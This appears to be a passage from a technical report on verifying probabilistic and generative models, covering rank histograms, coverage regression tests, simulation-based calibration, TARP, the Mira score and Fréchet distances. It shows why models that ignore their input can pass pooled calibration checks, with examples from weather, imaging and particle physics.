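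Biases that differ between regimes can also produce a U-shaped histogram, as Hamill pointed out. Suppose a model's spread is correct, but its centre is one standard deviation too high on half of the days and equally far too low on the other half. The lowest and highest tenths of its distribution then each contain the true outcome 20% of the time rather than 10%. Someone who read this as underdispersion and widened the distribution would flatten the histogram without correcting either bias.

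The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each regime, but the evaluator has to define the regimes by the input, not the ensemble. Suppose a perfect model draws one sample per input, and the evaluator selects the cases in which the sample is above the median of its distribution. The truth is below the sample in 75% of these cases, because the selection keeps only high samples. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) examines histograms for subsets of cases.

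Correlated cases cause a different kind of false alarm. They leave the expected histogram flat but make chance departures from flatness larger and smoother. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated forecasts and outcomes from the same distribution, with a correlation of 0.7 between successive times. In one run of 1,000 time steps, the histogram had a pronounced slope, which would normally indicate bias. The slopes averaged out over 20 runs.

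With real data there is only one run, so Marzban and colleagues resample whole seasons and plot the range of values for each bar. An ordinary chi-square test treats the cases as independent, so it can give misleadingly small p-values. Marzban and colleagues note that the tests in *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) also assume independence.

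Neighbouring grid cells are correlated too, but evaluators often pool them. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), for example, pools ranks over grid points, start dates and lead times. Schillinger and colleagues point out that pooling can also hide errors, since a wet bias in one place may cancel a dry bias in another. They therefore also draw a histogram for each location, add up its absolute departures from flatness and average the totals. With ten ranks and 1,000 independent days, even a perfect model would average about 0.08 by chance, so the evaluator has to allow for this.

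### Ranking whole fields

A rank histogram requires outcomes that can be put in order, so it cannot be applied directly to whole images or weather maps. The evaluator can instead use a function that reduces each map to one number, then rank the numbers. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) proves that the ranks are uniform for any such function if the samples come from the true conditional distribution. As before, this is because applying one function to m + 1 interchangeable maps gives m + 1 interchangeable numbers.

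If a model draws the two rain cells independently when their true correlation is 0.9, the rank histogram for each cell is still flat. The missing correlation shows up when the evaluator ranks the sum or the difference of the two cells. For the sum, the truth falls in the lowest or highest tenth of the model's distribution 35% of the time instead of the correct 20%, so the histogram is U-shaped. For the difference, the truth almost never falls in those tenths, so the histogram has an extreme hump in the middle.

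Smith and Hansen (2004), in *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree*, proposed a more general reduction. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, where each map counts as one point in a space with as many dimensions as the map has cells. The method works as follows:

1. Measure the length of the tree that connects the m samples.
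2. Replace each sample in turn with the true outcome, and measure the length of the new tree.
3. Rank the first length among all m + 1 lengths.

If the truth lies far from the ensemble, every tree that includes it tends to be long, so the length of the tree without it ranks low too often. Smith and Hansen tested the method on a two-dimensional chaotic system, using 5,000 ensembles of eight members. When they drew the two coordinates of the truth independently, each coordinate still had the correct distribution, but the tree histogram was not flat.

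They then applied the tree histogram to 196 ECMWF forecasts of the height of a pressure level across the Northern Hemisphere, on maps of 69,173 numbers. The ordinary histogram for a single location gave no evidence that the longer forecasts were unreliable. The tree histogram was visibly uneven after only one day, and by day ten the truth lay systematically far from the ensemble. However, the tree lengths don't distinguish a biased ensemble from one that is too narrow.

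Other reductions lose different information. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, examined an older method that, for each map, counts how many maps are less than or equal to it in every component. With 15 components, its histogram looked nearly flat even though the ensemble had only half the correct spread. In high dimensions, hardly any map is below another in every component, so most counts are tied and random tie-breaking determines the ranks.

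They proposed two alternatives. The average rank is the mean of the truth's ranks across the components. It shows the direction of a bias, but a positive bias in some components can cancel a negative one in others. Band depth measures how central a map is within the ensemble, averaged over the components, so it detects outlying maps but not their direction. Neither is best for every error in the dependence between components. When the true correlations oscillated with distance around the predicted ones, the tree histogram was clearly uneven while the average-rank histogram was flat. When the true correlations were much stronger at long distances, the average rank showed the error most clearly and the tree histogram was almost flat.

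Allen and colleagues prefer several simple functions, each aimed at one property. They tested them on simulated maps of 30 by 30 cells with 20 samples per ensemble, and checked errors in the average level separately on outcomes with ten components:

| Number computed from each map | Errors that bent the histogram | Errors that it missed or confused |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cells | Wrong average level | Largely insensitive to the rest |
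| Variance across cells | Wrong variance, wrong correlations | Confused these two with each other |
| Similarity of neighbouring cells, relative to the variance | Wrong correlations | Wrong variance |
| Share of cells above a threshold | Wrong correlations | Wrong variance |
| Difference in variation between directions | Wrong directional pattern | All the others |

None of the other functions detected the error in the directional pattern, so an evaluator who had not thought to look for it would have missed it. Allen and colleagues also ranked by the energy score. This test is powerful, but its histograms had almost the same shape for nearly every error, so they did not help to identify the cause.

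An input-blind model has a flat histogram for every function of the map alone, so even a complete set of these functions would not reveal the error. To detect it, the evaluator needs a function that also depends on the input.

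## Coverage tests that look at the input

The input-blind model is an extreme case. Many models that use some of the input and ignore the rest also have flat rank histograms.

### Why a partly blind model passes

Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, proved this for PIT values. Let g(x) be the part of the input that the model uses, or any summary of it, and suppose that the model is exactly right given that part:

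q(y|x) = p(y|g(x)).

Then its PIT values are uniform. The proof is short:

1. Take all the inputs for which g(x) has the same value z. The model makes the same prediction for all of them, namely p(y|z).
2. Taken together, the outcomes that go with these inputs also follow p(y|z), by definition.
3. The prediction is therefore correct for this group as a whole, so the group's PIT values are uniform.
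4. This holds for every z, so the PIT values are also uniform over all inputs.

Suppose a model predicts the exact distribution of the outcome given a summary g(x) of the input. Its PIT values are exactly uniform, so more data would not help a uniformity test detect what the summary leaves out. If g is constant, the model is input-blind, but g can also be a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a linear model, or the few variables that a selection procedure kept. All these models are auto-calibrated. Conversely, every auto-calibrated model is exactly right given some summary of the input, since g(x) can be the prediction itself.

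### Regressing coverage on the input

At a single input, PIT values would settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues show that they are uniform given x only if q(y|x) = p(y|x). Checking this directly would take many outcomes for the same x, so they estimate coverage as a function of the input instead. For any probability α, let

r_α(x) = P( PIT value < α, given x ).

The model is right at x if r_α(x) = α for every α. In the earlier example, where the truth is N(x,1), the input-blind model's local coverage is far from α, even though the average is exactly right:

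| Input | PIT below 0.1 | PIT below 0.5 | PIT below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 21% | 84% | 99.8% |
| x = 0 | 3.5% | 50% | 96.5% |
| x = 1 | 0.2% | 16% | 79% |
| All inputs | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The test works as follows:

1. Compute the PIT value for each held-out pair. If the model supplies only samples, use the share of them that are no higher than the true outcome.
2. Choose a grid of values of α. For each one, record a 1 for every pair whose PIT value is below α and a 0 for the others.
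3. Regress these ones and zeros on x, using a kernel smoother, a random forest, a neural network or any other method. The fitted value is an estimate of r_α(x).
4. At an input of interest, compute T(x), the average over the grid of the squared difference between the estimate and α.
5. Replace all the PIT values by uniform random numbers, keep the inputs, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The p-value is the share of these simulated runs in which T(x) is larger than it was for the real data.

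This is the local coverage test. The global coverage test averages T(x) over all held-out inputs and obtains its p-value in the same way. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the global test first and, if it rejects the model, using local tests to find where the model fails. Because that means testing many inputs, they also advise controlling the proportion of false discoveries.

The p-values are valid however poor the regression is. If q = p, the real PIT values are themselves uniform random numbers unrelated to x, so the real and simulated runs have the same distribution. No assumption about p is necessary, apart from continuous outcomes. (With a small ensemble, the evaluator should simulate random ranks instead of uniform numbers.)

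The test's power depends on whether the regression can find the pattern in the ones and zeros. In the example above, the PIT value is below 0.5 for 25% of positive inputs and 75% of negative ones, so comparing the two halves would expose the input-blind model with about 30 cases. In the fixed-rule world, coverage jumps between tiny cells, so any regression that averages over neighbouring inputs returns α everywhere. Zhao and colleagues found that power was related to the regression's mean squared error, which the evaluator can measure, so they choose the regression with the smallest error on validation data.

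Their simplest experiment has two inputs with a correlation of 0.8 and an outcome drawn from N(x₁ + x₂, 1). They trained one model on x₁ alone and another on both inputs. With 200 test cases, both models had acceptable PIT histograms. The global test rejected the model that ignored x₂ (p = 0.004) but not the other (p = 0.894). The local tests also located the error, with p-values that fell as x₂ moved away from 0.8x₁, the best guess for x₂ given x₁ alone.

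In another experiment, the input was a simulated 20-by-20-pixel image of a galaxy and the outcome was an artificial redshift, a measure of distance. Zhao and colleagues divided the galaxies into four groups by shape and gave each group a different redshift distribution. One of these distributions had two peaks, but their network could predict only normal distributions. The global test rejected the network's predictions (p < 0.001), and the local tests showed that they fitted the roundest galaxies well and the other three groups badly.

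A third experiment shows that the best-scoring of several models can still fail such a test. Zhao and colleagues compared nine versions of a network that infers a galaxy's rotation angle and chose the one with the lowest estimated Kullback–Leibler loss on 1,000 test images. That version failed the global test (p < 0.001). It was accurate for the rounder galaxies, which made up 90% of the data, but severely biased for the elongated ones.

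### Highest-density coverage

For an outcome with many components, the evaluator can apply the regression test to any function of the outcome, such as total rainfall. The evaluator can also test the highest-density value, which is the model's probability of outcomes with a higher density than the true one. This value is uniform if q = p. The highest-density outcomes form the smallest region with a given probability, so testing these values checks the coverage of such regions.

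When pooled over inputs, highest-density values miss the same kind of error as PIT values, which Zhao and colleagues prove by a similar argument. Regressing the values on x can detect that error but can still miss others. For example, suppose that at some input a model predicts N(0,1), while the true outcome has the same distribution of absolute values but is never negative. The density of N(0,1) depends only on the absolute value, so the highest-density values are uniform at that input even though the prediction is wrong.

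When Zhao and colleagues tried the local version on two-component outcomes with 1,000 test points, it flagged the regions where the model was too wide or badly centred, but not a region where the true distribution had slightly heavier tails than the model's. The method also requires the model's density, which many generative models do not provide.

### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian statisticians have a similar problem when they check software that infers unknown parameters from data. The software should draw samples from the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. In this report's terms, the data are the input x and the parameters are the outcome y. The prior, the distribution of the parameters before any data arrive, is the pooled distribution.

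Simulation-based calibration checks the software on artificial data:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from that parameter.
3. Run the software on the data set to get m posterior samples.
4. Record the rank of the original parameter among the samples.
5. Repeat, and check whether the ranks are uniform.

This is a rank histogram for which the evaluator can generate as many pairs of parameter and data set as the computing budget allows. But each data set still has only one true parameter, and software can pass by ignoring the data and returning samples from the prior, because the true parameter was also drawn from the prior.

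Many papers treated this as an inherent limitation of the method. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that the limitation comes from ranking only the parameters. They instead rank a quantity f(x, y) that depends on both the data x and the parameters y. A correct posterior still gives uniform ranks, for the same reason as with functions of the parameters alone.

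A useful choice of f is the likelihood, p(x|y), the probability or density of the observed data if the parameter is y. The true parameter produced the data, so it usually gives them a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior. In the example with N(x,1), the true outcome has a higher likelihood than a sample from the input-blind model 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected of a correct model.

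There is a more general reason to expect the likelihood to work. Modrák and colleagues proved that if f is the ratio p(y|x)/q(y|x), the ranks are uniform only if q equals p almost everywhere. Wherever the model is wrong, the truth tends to have a higher ratio than the model's samples, so errors at different inputs add up instead of cancelling. An evaluator cannot compute this ratio without knowing p. But for a model that returns the prior, Bayes' rule gives

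p(y|x) / q(y|x) = p(x|y) / p(x).

Since p(x) is the same for every sample at a given x, ranking by likelihood is equivalent to ranking by the ideal ratio.

Modrák and colleagues tested this on a problem with two correlated parameters, where they could plant errors in a known posterior:

| Planted error | Ranks of each parameter | Ranks of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all three data points | Uniform | Clear failure after a handful of simulations |
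| Ignores one of three data points | Uniform | Failure after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores one of 20 data points | Uniform | Only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations |
| Ignores the correlation between the parameters | Uniform | Failure, sooner than for any other quantity |

In the third case, the likelihood of the ignored data point alone revealed the error relatively quickly. A model that is exactly right given g(x) passes for every f that uses the data only through g(x), which is the counterpart here of the partial-input theorem. The evaluator therefore has to choose an f that uses the part of the input the model may have ignored.

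Other quantities sometimes reveal errors sooner than the likelihood. In another of their experiments, ranks were too low for some data sets and too high for others, and the two errors cancelled. Testing the absolute value of a parameter revealed this much sooner than testing the likelihood. They also tested three ways of coding an ordered list of proportions, one of which had an exponent that was off by one. The smallest proportion and the prior density revealed the mistake quickly, but the likelihood was slow to reveal it. Testing more quantities catches more errors but increases the risk of a false alarm.

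The method transfers directly to some generative models, such as those used in MRI, where the physics of the scanner gives a formula for how probable a set of measurements is for a given image. No such formula relates the coarse weather maps of a global model to the fine maps of a regional one, so evaluators need a different f for that task.

### Balls around a reference point

A simple alternative is the distance between the outcome and some chosen point. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, built a test called TARP (tests of accuracy with random points) on this idea:

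1. For each held-out input, choose a reference point c in the space of outcomes.
2. Draw a ball around c that just reaches the true outcome.
3. Compute u, the share of the model's samples that fall inside the ball.
4. Check whether the values of u are uniform over all the held-out pairs.

In effect, u is the rank of the true outcome when the outcomes are sorted by their distance from c. The test needs only samples and works for outcomes of any dimension. Lemos and colleagues plot how often u falls below each probability. This coverage curve is the diagonal for a correct model.

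"Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference" proves that correct TARP coverage is necessary and sufficient for the model's conditional distribution q to equal the true one, p. The proof of sufficiency requires correct coverage at every probability level and for every function c(x) that assigns a reference point to each input. It also assumes that the densities are continuous and that q is positive wherever p is. Testing with one set of reference points is not enough, and if the points do not depend on x, a model that ignores x and samples from the marginal distribution of outcomes passes.

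In the N(x,1) example, suppose the evaluator places the reference point at 0 for every input. Over all inputs, the true outcomes and the input-blind model's samples then have the same distribution of distances from 0, so u is uniform. If the reference point is x instead, the true outcome is typically 1 away from it and the samples are typically √3 away, so the ball contains a third of the samples on average instead of half.

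Lemos and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with 500 simulated data sets of 50 measurements each. A model that returned the prior passed both highest-density coverage and TARP with random reference points. It failed TARP when they placed each reference point at the first measurement plus a random number. Their other experiments used reference points unrelated to the input. In one of these, TARP detected a bias they had designed, which highest-density coverage could not detect.

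They also tested TARP on gravitational lensing, in which a massive galaxy distorts the image of another galaxy behind it. The task was to recover the undistorted 256-pixel image. They compared an exact sampler with a diffusion-based approximation known to be slightly biased, using 500 simulations and 1,000 samples for each. Only the exact sampler's curve followed the diagonal.

### A score with a known target

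Coverage curves do not provide an obvious ranking of several imperfect models. The Mira score, which Sharief and colleagues introduced in *MIRA*, reduces a similar comparison to one number. For each held-out pair:

1. Choose a centre c at random, and draw one extra sample from the model.
2. Draw a ball around c that just reaches the extra sample.
3. Count how many of the model's other N samples fall inside the ball, and call this number n.
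4. Note whether the true outcome falls inside.
5. Record (n + 1)/(N + 2) if it does and (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) if it does not.

The score is the average of these values over many balls and pairs. Each value is the probability, if the model is correct, that the truth would fall inside or outside the ball as it did. When the N samples and the extra one are sorted by distance from c, these N + 1 points leave N + 2 gaps. If q = p, the truth is equally likely to fall in any of them. The ball contains n + 1 of the gaps, so the truth falls inside it with probability (n + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

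With many samples, the recorded value approaches λ if the truth is inside the ball and 1 − λ if it is outside, where λ is the model's probability for the ball. The extra sample comes from the model, so λ is uniform between 0 and 1. For a correct model, the truth is inside with probability λ, and the expected score is

∫ ( λ² + (1 − λ)² ) dλ = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

For finite N it is (2N + 3)/(3(N + 2)), which is 0.660 with 50 samples.

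The score is closely related to TARP. Let u again be the model's probability of being closer to c than the truth is. The truth is inside the ball whenever λ exceeds u, so averaging over the extra sample gives

∫ from u to 1 of λ dλ + ∫ from 0 to u of (1 − λ) dλ = ½ + u(1 − u).

Since u(1 − u) lies between 0 and ¼, the score lies between ½ and ¾. It approaches ½ when the truth is always closer to c than nearly all the samples, or always farther from c than nearly all of them. Too little spread lowers the score by making u fall more often near 0 or 1, while too much spread raises it by making u fall more often near ½. If the centres lie far outside the range of outcomes, a normal model with 20% too little spread scores 0.646, and one with 25% too much scores 0.686.

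This also explains why a score of 2/3 is necessary but not sufficient. It requires only that u(1 − u) average 1/6, which is true of many distributions besides the uniform one. With the same distant centres, suppose the truth is N(0,1) at every input. A model that predicts N(0.71, 1.25²) is biased and too wide, yet it scores 2/3 because the two errors offset. An input-blind model also scores exactly 2/3 if the centres do not depend on the input, since u is then uniform when pooled over all inputs.

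Sharief and colleagues describe a less efficient variant that uses only the balls containing the truth, and prove that it gives the correct distribution of values only if the truth's rank is uniform. But the ranks are still pooled over inputs, so a model that ignores the input x also passes this variant unless the balls' centres depend on x.

With one ball per pair, the standard error of a correct model's score is √(1/(18L)) for L pairs, or 0.024 for 100 pairs. Using many balls per pair reduces it to at most about √(1/(180L)), or 0.0075 for 100 pairs.

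In the main experiments, Mira usually ranked models in the expected order:

- **Planted errors.** With 1,000 pairs of two-component outcomes, a model with too little spread scored about 0.62 and one with too much scored about 0.70.
- **Handwritten digits.** Two models generated images of a requested digit. A diffusion model scored close to 2/3, while a variational autoencoder, an older type of generative model, scored about 0.56.
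- **Gravitational lensing.** With 100 simulated observations, Mira identified the correct physical model among four candidates. In a harder version with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, it did so with only 16 true images.
- **MRI reconstruction.** Sharief and colleagues compared five methods that guide a pretrained diffusion model with the measurements. Most reconstructed the images accurately, but the best Mira score was only 0.58, on six test images.

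Another experiment compared Mira with simulation-based calibration. The input was a set of proportions for the digits 0, 2 and 4, and the outcome was one image of a digit sampled with those probabilities. Mira gave about 0.68 to the exact distribution, 0.63 to a slightly wrong one and 0.50 to a model that ignored the proportions. But the last model also added much more noise to its images. If the three digits are equally common overall, ignoring the proportions alone would leave the score at 2/3, so the noise must have caused the low score.

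Simulation-based calibration applied to individual pixels rejected all three models, including the exact one, perhaps because it pooled ranks from correlated pixels. When applied to random combinations of pixels, it accepted the exact model but did not reliably detect the slightly wrong one.

### Keeping the reference rules apart

Remy and colleagues looked for a version of TARP that an imperfect model cannot pass. They define a reference rule as a function that assigns a reference point to every input. The original test draws a new random reference point for each input and pools all the results in one curve, so errors can cancel across reference points as well as across inputs.

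A single rule can miss an error even if it depends on the input. Suppose there are two equally common inputs. Under rule A, the model's 50% balls contain the true outcome 70% of the time at the first input and 30% at the second. Under rule B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Coverage averages exactly 50% under either rule. But if the evaluator uses rule A at the first input and rule B at the second, the average is (70% + 40%)/2 = 55%, which reveals the error.

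Remy and colleagues therefore compute a discrepancy for each rule before averaging. Let F(α) be the share of held-out pairs for which u is at most α under a given rule. Their loss is

average over rules of ∫ ( F(α) − α )² dα.

Squaring before averaging prevents errors under different rules from cancelling. To prevent errors at different inputs from cancelling, the collection of rules must meet two conditions. First, at every input, the reference points must come arbitrarily close to every possible outcome. Second, for any two rules and any flat boundary through the space of inputs, the collection must include a rule that applies the first on one side and the second on the other. If both conditions hold and the densities are continuous and positive, the loss is zero only if q equals p at almost every input.

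In practice, the test starts from a point estimate of the outcome, such as a simple reconstruction of the image. It then splits the inputs with a random flat boundary and shifts the estimates by a different random amount on each side. The test can try only finitely many rules, so a small loss still doesn't prove that the model is right.

The method was designed for training. A hard count of samples inside a ball has no useful gradient, so Remy and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation and add the loss to the model's ordinary training objective.

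They first compared it with a loss based on highest-density coverage, on a problem with normal distributions, eight unknown numbers and fewer measurements than unknowns. The highest-density loss has many minimisers. A one-dimensional version uses the earlier example, in which the truth is N(x,1). Consider the models

q(y|x) = N( wx, 1 + (1 − w)² ).

With w = 1 this is the true distribution, and with w = 0 it is the input-blind model. For every w, the difference between the true outcome and the predicted centre is (1 − w)x plus noise of variance 1. Over all inputs, this difference has variance 1 + (1 − w)², as the model predicts, so every interval has the right average coverage. But the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is ½ log(1 + (1 − w)²), which rises from zero at w = 1 to 0.35 at w = 0. Models with w between 0 and 1 respond too weakly to x, but they do respond to every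 change in it, so the partial-input theorem does not cover them, yet they still pass the average coverage test.

In the eight-dimensional problem, training on highest-density coverage also produced a biased model with too much spread, while training on the TARP loss recovered the true distribution. The highest-density coverage error could not distinguish the two models, although their Kullback–Leibler divergences from the truth were very different.

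Remy and colleagues then trained a conditional diffusion model for each of three imaging problems: MRI, a fluid-flow problem, and inverse scattering, which reconstructs an object from the waves it scatters. All three models were overconfident, with Mira scores between 0.51 and 0.61, and further ordinary training did not help. They then continued training with one of three additional losses: the energy score, the CRPS averaged over pixels, or the TARP loss.

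- On inverse scattering, the Mira score was 0.53 with the energy score, 0.57 with the CRPS and 0.68 with the TARP loss. Only the last was consistent with a correct model.
- On the fluid-flow problem, all three losses brought the Mira score into the expected range. The TARP loss gave the lowest coverage error, at 0.11 compared with 0.17 for the better of the other two.
- On MRI, the energy score gave the lowest coverage error but its Mira score still indicated overconfidence. Only the TARP loss reached the expected range for Mira.

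The energy score is strictly proper, but training may not reach its minimum. In a simple example with normal distributions, Remy and colleagues found that when a model's centre is wrong, the energy score changes much less with the spread than the TARP loss does. Noisy training steps on the energy score are then less likely to correct the spread.

These results do not establish that the TARP-trained models learned p(y|x). The loss widened their distributions by 15% to 58%, and a model with a biased centre and too much spread can also have a Mira score of 2/3. There is some evidence of this on the fluid-flow problem, where training with the energy score or the CRPS made the average of the samples more accurate but training with the TARP loss did not. Remy and colleagues acknowledge that the extra spread may partly compensate for remaining errors in the centre.

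The MRI model's Mira score also depended on how the samples were generated. Remy and colleagues trained the model with a 20-step sampler. When they used 100 or 500 steps, which should approximate the model's distribution more closely, its score fell below that of the model trained without any additional loss. They suggest that part of the apparent calibration only compensated for the short sampler's errors. Evaluators should therefore test a model with the sampler settings its users will have.

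## Comparing generated and real samples in bulk

Scores, ranks and coverage tests compare each true outcome with the ensemble for its own input. Many published evaluations use a simpler method, comparing the pooled generated samples for all inputs with the pooled true outcomes. True outcomes are plentiful for this comparison because every input supplies one draw from the pooled distribution, but pooling discards the link between outcomes and inputs.

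### Histograms, spectra and image features

For a single quantity, such as the rainfall in one grid cell, the evaluator can make histograms of the true and generated values and measure the difference between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Wasserstein-1 distance doesn't require bins. If the two collections are the same size, the evaluator sorts each one and averages the absolute differences between values of the same rank.

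For weather maps, a common choice is the power spectrum, which shows how much of a map's variance comes from waves of each length. Maps that are too smooth have too little power at short wavelengths.

For images, evaluators often use the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The evaluator computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the features for the real images, and m̂ and Ĉ for the generated ones. Then

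FID = ‖m − m̂‖² + Tr( C + Ĉ − 2(CĈ)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The formula treats both sets of features as normally distributed, so the FID is zero whenever the means and covariances agree. Dahal and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data*, give an example in which they agree but the distributions differ. Three independent numbers can each follow N(0,1) or be uniform between −√3 and √3, and the means and covariances are the same either way.

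An input-blind model passes all these comparisons because it samples from the pooled distribution. Even randomly shuffling a perfect model's outputs among the inputs would not change any histogram, spectrum or FID. A clear mismatch still proves the model wrong, because if q equals p at every input, the pooled distributions must also agree.

When the inputs are class labels, evaluators often add a classifier that checks whether each image shows the requested class. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what this check can miss, using two classes whose features form rings. In a version of that example, the real rings have radii of 1 and 3, and the generated rings have radii of 1.5 and about 2.78 (adjusted slightly from the paper's figures so that the variances match). The FID is zero, and a circle of radius 2 separates the classes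 perfectly in both collections, yet both classes have the wrong distribution. Computing the distance within each class reveals the error, but that requires many true outcomes per label, and inputs such as a blurred photograph or a weather map have only one each.

### The protocol behind the jet study

Particle physicists often judge models by their average error, which rewards a model for predicting the average outcome. Baattrup and colleagues, in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, show that such predictions are too narrow when pooled, because

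variance of y = average of Var(y|x) + variance of E(y|x).

In the N(x,1) example, the outcomes have a variance of 2, while the predicted averages have a variance of only 1. Penalising the model for this mismatch does not ensure that it learns the conditional distribution, because a model that predicts the single value √2·x for each input has exactly the right pooled distribution, N(0,2), but no spread at any input.

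Baattrup and colleagues therefore proposed three checks: the CRPS, the coverage of the model's regions, and a chi-square comparison of pooled histograms that uses one random sample per input. They applied these to about 950,000 simulated collisions that produced pairs of top quarks. Two neutrinos escape the detector in each collision, so several configurations fit the same measurements. The results for one angle were:

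| Model | Root-mean-square error | CRPS | Chi-square | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on squared error | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 | – |
| Same, with a penalty for pooled mismatch | 1.517 | 0.950 | 11,015 | – |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 | 0.024 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 | 0.089 |

The flows, which are generative models, have higher average error but do much better on the CRPS and the pooled histogram. The two flows have similar scores, but the continuous one has nearly four times the coverage error of the other.

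The paper gives 99 as the expected chi-square for a correct model. But both histograms contain random noise, so a correct model's expected value can be as high as 198 if the input provides little information about the angle. The flows are therefore closer to passing than they appear in the table.

Dumbre and Dube point out that a sampler that ignored its input would pass both the histogram and coverage checks. Only the CRPS, or coverage computed separately for different kinds of input, would reveal the problem.

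### Jets from a sampler that ignores the parton

Dumbre and Dube tested this on their 10.8 million parton–jet pairs. They trained a mixture density network, which outputs a weighted mixture of eight normal distributions, and a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into a plausible jet step by step. They compared both with a sampler that draws from all the jets regardless of the parton.

The sampler matched the pooled distribution better than the mixture network did on all four outputs, in each of three random splits of the data. The network's KL divergence was between 3.65 and 22.39 times as large as the sampler's, and its Wasserstein-1 distance was between 3.75 and 18.02 times as large. The flow-matching model came closer to the sampler's results. On momentum and mass, the better of the two models varied from split to split. On the two angles, the sampler was better in every split,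 and the flow-matching model's KL divergence was on average 4.1 and 6.4 times as large.

These ratios make the network look worse than it is. The sampler's KL divergence was about 0.0002, which is only sampling noise, while the network's was between 0.001 and 0.004. A normal distribution whose spread is wrong by 3% to 6% has a divergence in that range.

Dividing the output by the input doesn't help either. The momentum output is already the ratio of the jet's momentum to the parton's, but a pooled histogram shows only the distribution of this ratio over all partons, which the sampler reproduces.

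The CRPS reversed the ranking, with both trained models beating the sampler on every output. The two models differed by at most 0.0007 of the sampler's CRPS, although the mixture network matched the pooled histograms worse in every case. The pooled comparison thus revealed a small error that barely affected the CRPS. Overfitting also had little effect on the CRPS. When the network trained for 62 epochs beyond its best point, its logarithmic score on held-out pairs worsened by 0.046 per pair, but its CRPS rose by only 0.18%.

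Skill depends on how varied the test partons are, so Dumbre and Dube also computed it within narrow bins of parton momentum. The reference in each bin is a sampler that knows the bin but nothing else about the parton. The table gives their estimates of the best attainable skill, which both models nearly reached:

| Output | All partons | Within 14 momentum bins | Within 84 bins of momentum and type |
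|---|---|---|---|
| Relative momentum | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Relative mass | 28.7% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Angle to the beam | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Angle around the beam | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The parton's momentum and type therefore provide most of its information about the jet's mass. The skill of 28.7% mainly reflects the wide range of partons in the test set, and anyone who quotes a skill within bins has to state the bins.

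### The best score the parton allows

The estimates in the table come from the nearest-neighbour method, in which jets from similar partons serve as repeated draws. Dumbre and Dube computed the fair CRPS of these ensembles for 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 neighbours. They plotted the scores against the average distance to the farthest neighbour, fitted a straight line, and took the line's value at distance zero as the best attainable score.

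For any fixed number of neighbours, the expected score cannot be better than the best attainable one. The borrowed jets come from F̄, the average of the conditional distributions around the parton, and using F̄ instead of the true F adds ∫(F̄ − F)² dz to the expected score. Extending a straight line to distance zero can break this limit. If the score rises increasingly fast with distance, the line falls below the true curve at zero. In these data, the line was almost flat and redrawing the reference jets could change the sign of its slope, so the estimate could fall on either side of the true limit.

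The line can be flat even when the neighbours are too far apart. In the fixed-rule world, where every tiny cell of inputs has its own predetermined outcome, neighbours from different cells agree only by chance. The expected score is then 0.25 for any number of neighbours, so the line is flat, although the best attainable score is zero. Because the method lacks repeated outcomes for each input, it assumes instead that p(y|x) changes slowly with x. A hidden rule of this kind is physically implausible for jets, but the scores cannot rule it out.

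Measured as a fraction of the sampler's CRPS, both models' average scores were within 0.005 of the estimate on every output. For the angle around the beam, the available skill is only 0.013, so a model could miss more than a third of it and still be within that margin. For normal distributions, a model with about 14% too little spread would also be within the margin, even though its 90% intervals would contain the outcome only 84% of the time. Each score covers one output, so the agreement is no evidence that the models capture how the four outputs vary together.

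A lookup table provides better evidence that larger networks would not help much. Dumbre and Dube sorted the training partons into 17,280 cells by momentum, direction, type and number of simultaneous collisions, then predicted each test jet by drawing from the jets in the matching cell. The table has no trained parameters, yet it achieved 98.8% of the flow model's skill on mass and 90.8% on momentum. It did worse on the angles, with 84.6% for the angle around the beam and 60.8% for the angle to the beam.

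The method gives a misleadingly low CRPS if a test parton remains in the reference data, because the parton is then its own nearest neighbour and one member of the borrowed ensemble is exactly right. With five neighbours, this lowered the CRPS by 40%.

### Adding the input to the Fréchet distance

A pooled comparison can detect a model that ignores its input if each outcome stays paired with its input. By the earlier argument about joint distributions, comparing (x, true outcome) pairs with (x, model sample) pairs is enough in principle to check the conditional distribution, even with only one true outcome per input.

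DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, apply this to the FID. Their Fréchet Joint Distance appends the input's features, multiplied by a constant α, to the image's features and uses the same formula. If α is zero, the result is the ordinary FID. They recommend setting α to the average length of the image features divided by that of the input features.

They tested the distance on 10,000 synthetic images of simple shapes. To imitate a model that puts objects in the wrong place, they took 30% of the images and swapped inputs between pairs that differed in only one respect, such as horizontal position. The FID did not change, because the images were the same. The joint distance rose with the size of the displacement when the inputs were outlines or bounding boxes. It stayed constant when the inputs were class labels, as it should, because class labels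 don't specify position.

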